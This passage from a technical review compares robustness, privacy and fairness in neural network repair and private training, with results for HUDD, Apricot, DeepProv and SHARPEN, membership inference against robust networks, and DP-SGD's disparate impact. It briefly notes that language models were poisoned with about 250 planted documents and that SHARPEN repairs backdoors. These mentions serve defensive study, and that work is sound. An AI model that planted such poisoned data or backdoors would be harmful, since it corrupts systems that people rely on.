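(The last cell omits a printed value of 34.27% for CIFAR-10S. It is probably a misprint, because the method hardly changed the network's accuracy there.)

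HUDD often improved accuracy the most, but it made the network less robust on every dataset, including ImageNet. You et al. suspect that it overfits to a small number of failures. FSGMix had milder side effects and slightly improved accuracy on all five datasets. HybridRepair lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10%.

Percentages make some of the fairness changes look larger than they are. On the face dataset, where the groups are races, the gap before repair was only 0.020, and HUDD's 23.8% improvement reduced it to 0.015. On CIFAR-10S the gap started at 0.319, so a 7% deterioration was a larger change in absolute terms. The groups in CIFAR-10S are colour and grey photographs, so only one of the two fairness tests concerned people.

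No method repaired errors best while also improving accuracy and preserving the other three properties. Apricot came close on handwritten digits. It trains extra networks on parts of the training data, then moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that got the failed cases right. It repaired over 70% of the errors and made attacks about 70% less successful, with few regressions. But it took almost 14 hours, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. GenMuNN caused almost no regressions, but it repaired nothing on four of the five datasets.

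Combining the old and new networks' answers reduced all three side effects in the example that You and colleagues describe in detail. They did not measure privacy or check any network against a formal safety rule.

### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable around each training image, which gives those images more influence over the network. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests whether this makes membership inference easier. The attacker sees an image that is equally likely to come from the training set or the test set, and guesses "training" if the network's confidence in the correct class is above a threshold.

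A second attack first alters the image to fool the network and then looks at the confidence. This works well on robust networks because training images resist the alteration, while new images often don't. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Altered training images classified correctly | Altered test images classified correctly | Attacker's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
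| Adversarial | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, rewarding similar outputs before and after alteration | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

An attacker who guessed would score 50%. Both kinds of adversarial training were equally robust on test images, yet one leaked considerably less than the other, so robustness alone does not determine how much a network leaks. Song and colleagues tested six defences, including three designed to give provable robustness, and all six leaked more than ordinary training. On a set of face photographs, the attacker's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as for an ordinary network.

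These results are from 2019. The most robust networks now train mainly on synthetic images, so they may leak less about each real photograph, unless the image generator memorised it.

Private training may harm robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) argues that DP-SGD, the private form of gradient descent, makes small networks less robust and less fair.

Differential privacy helps against poisoning because it limits the effect of every training record, including those an attacker wrote. If the attacker plants $k$ records, the probability of any result can change by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five planted records, that factor is 1.65. But with $\varepsilon = 2$ and 250 planted records, about the number of documents that poisoned the language models, it is $e^{500}$, which is too large to give any protection.

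### Privacy and fairness

DP-SGD caps the length of each record's gradient, which affects some groups more than others. Suppose a dataset has 90 records from a large group, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 from a small group, each with a gradient of length 4 because the network fits them badly. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the small group contributes 40 of a total of 130, or 31%. A cap of 1 reduces its contribution to 10 of 100, or 10%. The noise that DP-SGD adds then obscures the small group's signal more easily.

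*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) showed on several tasks that private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. It tended to fall most for classes that networks trained without privacy already handled badly.

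The accuracy a group loses under differentially private training depends on the complexity of its data as well as its size, so small groups don't always lose the most. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. In another, men lost more accuracy than women, although the ordinary network had been less accurate for women.

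Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether better training settings keep private training from widening gaps between groups. They trained small networks on six datasets with $\varepsilon = 5$. With settings chosen for ordinary training, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets. It widened the gap in acceptance rates on only two of the five datasets where they measured it, so the harm depends on the measure used.

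Choosing settings specifically for private training raised overall accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but eliminated the harm from private training on only one of the four datasets that had shown it. Demelius and colleagues didn't include the privacy loss from trying many settings in their value of $\varepsilon$.

Another remedy is to keep the cap from falling too low. Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the cap during training, and a cap that is too low can suppress the gradients of minority groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the cap and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-served class.

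Private synthetic records can be unfair too. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares generators that model everyone together with those that model each group separately. Separate models generally treated the groups more equally. But under strong privacy, they produced less useful data and disadvantaged the minority when the groups differed in size, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more. For MST, a simple generator, privacy had no visible effect on fairness, probably because the model's simplifications caused larger errors than the noise did.

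Privacy and fairness can also improve together. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study what happens when engineers protect privacy by adding noise to the inputs. They assume that each group has its own classifier and that the values of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. If the two averages are a distance $d$ apart, the curves have variance $\sigma^2$ and the noise has variance $\eta^2$, they measure how easily the classes can be told apart by

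$$\frac{d^2}{8(\sigma^2 + \eta^2)}.$$

Fairness here means that this number is similar for both groups. Nichani and colleagues proved that, depending on the data, noise can widen the difference between the groups, narrow it, or eliminate it at one noise level.

In one example, the two classes' averages are 5.5 apart in one group, with a standard deviation of 3, and 2.4 apart in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both classes are equally common, the best possible classifiers make errors on 18% of the first group and almost none of the second. Adding noise with a variance of about 2 raises both error rates to 20%. In another example, adding noise with a variance of 1 raises one group's error rate from 0.03% to 0.08% and the other's from 0.13% to 7.4%.

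The first example is fairer after the noise only because the classifier has become much worse for the group it used to serve well. A hospital would have little reason to want fairness gained this way. Demelius and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which stronger privacy made a network fairer by making its answers more random.

### Robustness and fairness

Adversarial training also affects classes unequally. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs much more than on those of cars and ships. It also protected cats and dogs less against attack. Ordinary training produced much smaller differences between classes.

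*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) partly attributes the inequality to classes that look alike. A small change can more easily make a cat resemble a dog than a car resemble a ship. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Both studies are from 2020 and compare kinds of object, so they don't establish how today's adversarial training would affect groups of people.

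In other cases robustness and fairness support each other. Suppose a proof shows that a network's answer stays the same when an applicant's working hours change by up to an hour a week, whatever the applicant's sex. This establishes both robustness to that change and individual fairness for the inputs the proof covers, but it doesn't establish group fairness.

### Conflicts that better data can't remove

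Some properties conflict mathematically. Demelius and colleagues list several measures of group fairness, including equal precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), equal miss rates (the share of true cases that the network misses) and equal false positive rates (the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, in a medical test). Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people from each of two groups for a disease that half of group A and a quarter of group B have, and the network has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. It then wrongly flags 100 of the 500 healthy people in group A (20%) and 50 of the 750 in group B (about 7%), so the false positive rates are unequal.

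| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 250 |
| Cases found | 400 | 200 |
| Positive predictions | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 |
| People without the disease | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |

A healthy person in group A is three times as likely to get a false positive. In general, if $p$ is the share of a group with the disease,

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate}).$$

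If both groups have equal precision and miss rates, their false positive rates can be equal only if the disease is equally common in both or the network never gives a false positive (leaving aside a network that finds no cases). The hospital could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by accepting 100 more false positives, but precision in that group would then fall to 57%. Reweighting the training data can change which measures are equal, but it doesn't remove this constraint, because the number of people who are ill stays the same.

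Perfect fairness also conflicts with differential privacy. Nichani and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that no useful classifier can have both. A simple version of the argument starts with a training procedure that is private with $\delta = 0$ and always returns a network with exactly equal miss rates on its dataset. Changing one record can't make a possible result impossible, because it changes each result's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Changing records one at a time can turn one dataset into any other, so any network the procedure can return for one dataset is possible for all of them. Each of these networks must therefore have equal miss rates on every dataset, which is true only of a network that gives everyone the same answer.

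Approximate fairness avoids this problem. Nichani and colleagues also cite a 2023 result that, under certain assumptions, the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records. A hospital with a million records may therefore face much less conflict between privacy and fairness than one with a thousand.

### How far researchers have tested one repair on several properties

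In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) present a repair system that they say could be used for robustness, privacy or fairness. It alters signals inside the network as the network runs, and leaves the training data and weights unchanged. For robustness, it compares each neuron's signals on ordinary and attacked images, then moves suspicious signals towards their usual values or switches them off.

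On a network for handwritten digits, the repair raised accuracy under a simple gradient attack from 5.9% to 73.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, from 97.7% to 97.1%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the same attack rose from 11.1% to 64.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.9% to 84.5%. The larger network also needed a separate detector to determine when to apply the repair.

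Even within robustness, a repair for one attack didn't always protect against others. When Ben Hmida and colleagues tuned the digit network's repair to an attack called SPSA, accuracy under a different attack, Square, fell from 38.4% to 27.6%.

The work on privacy and fairness is preliminary. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that some layers of a CIFAR-10 network produced different signals for training images and new ones. They found similar differences between the signals for men and women in a network that predicts income. That network was 83% accurate for men and 91% for women. They suggest that a repair could reduce these differences but didn't apply one.

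SHARPEN, the weight-editing method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, has been used to repair networks for backdoors, robustness and fairness. In the fairness tests, it reduced unfairness by an average of 78% and accuracy by 1.8%. But its developers measured only accuracy and the targeted property after each repair. They repaired fairness in small networks for income and credit records, and the other two properties in image classifiers, so no network received all three repairs.
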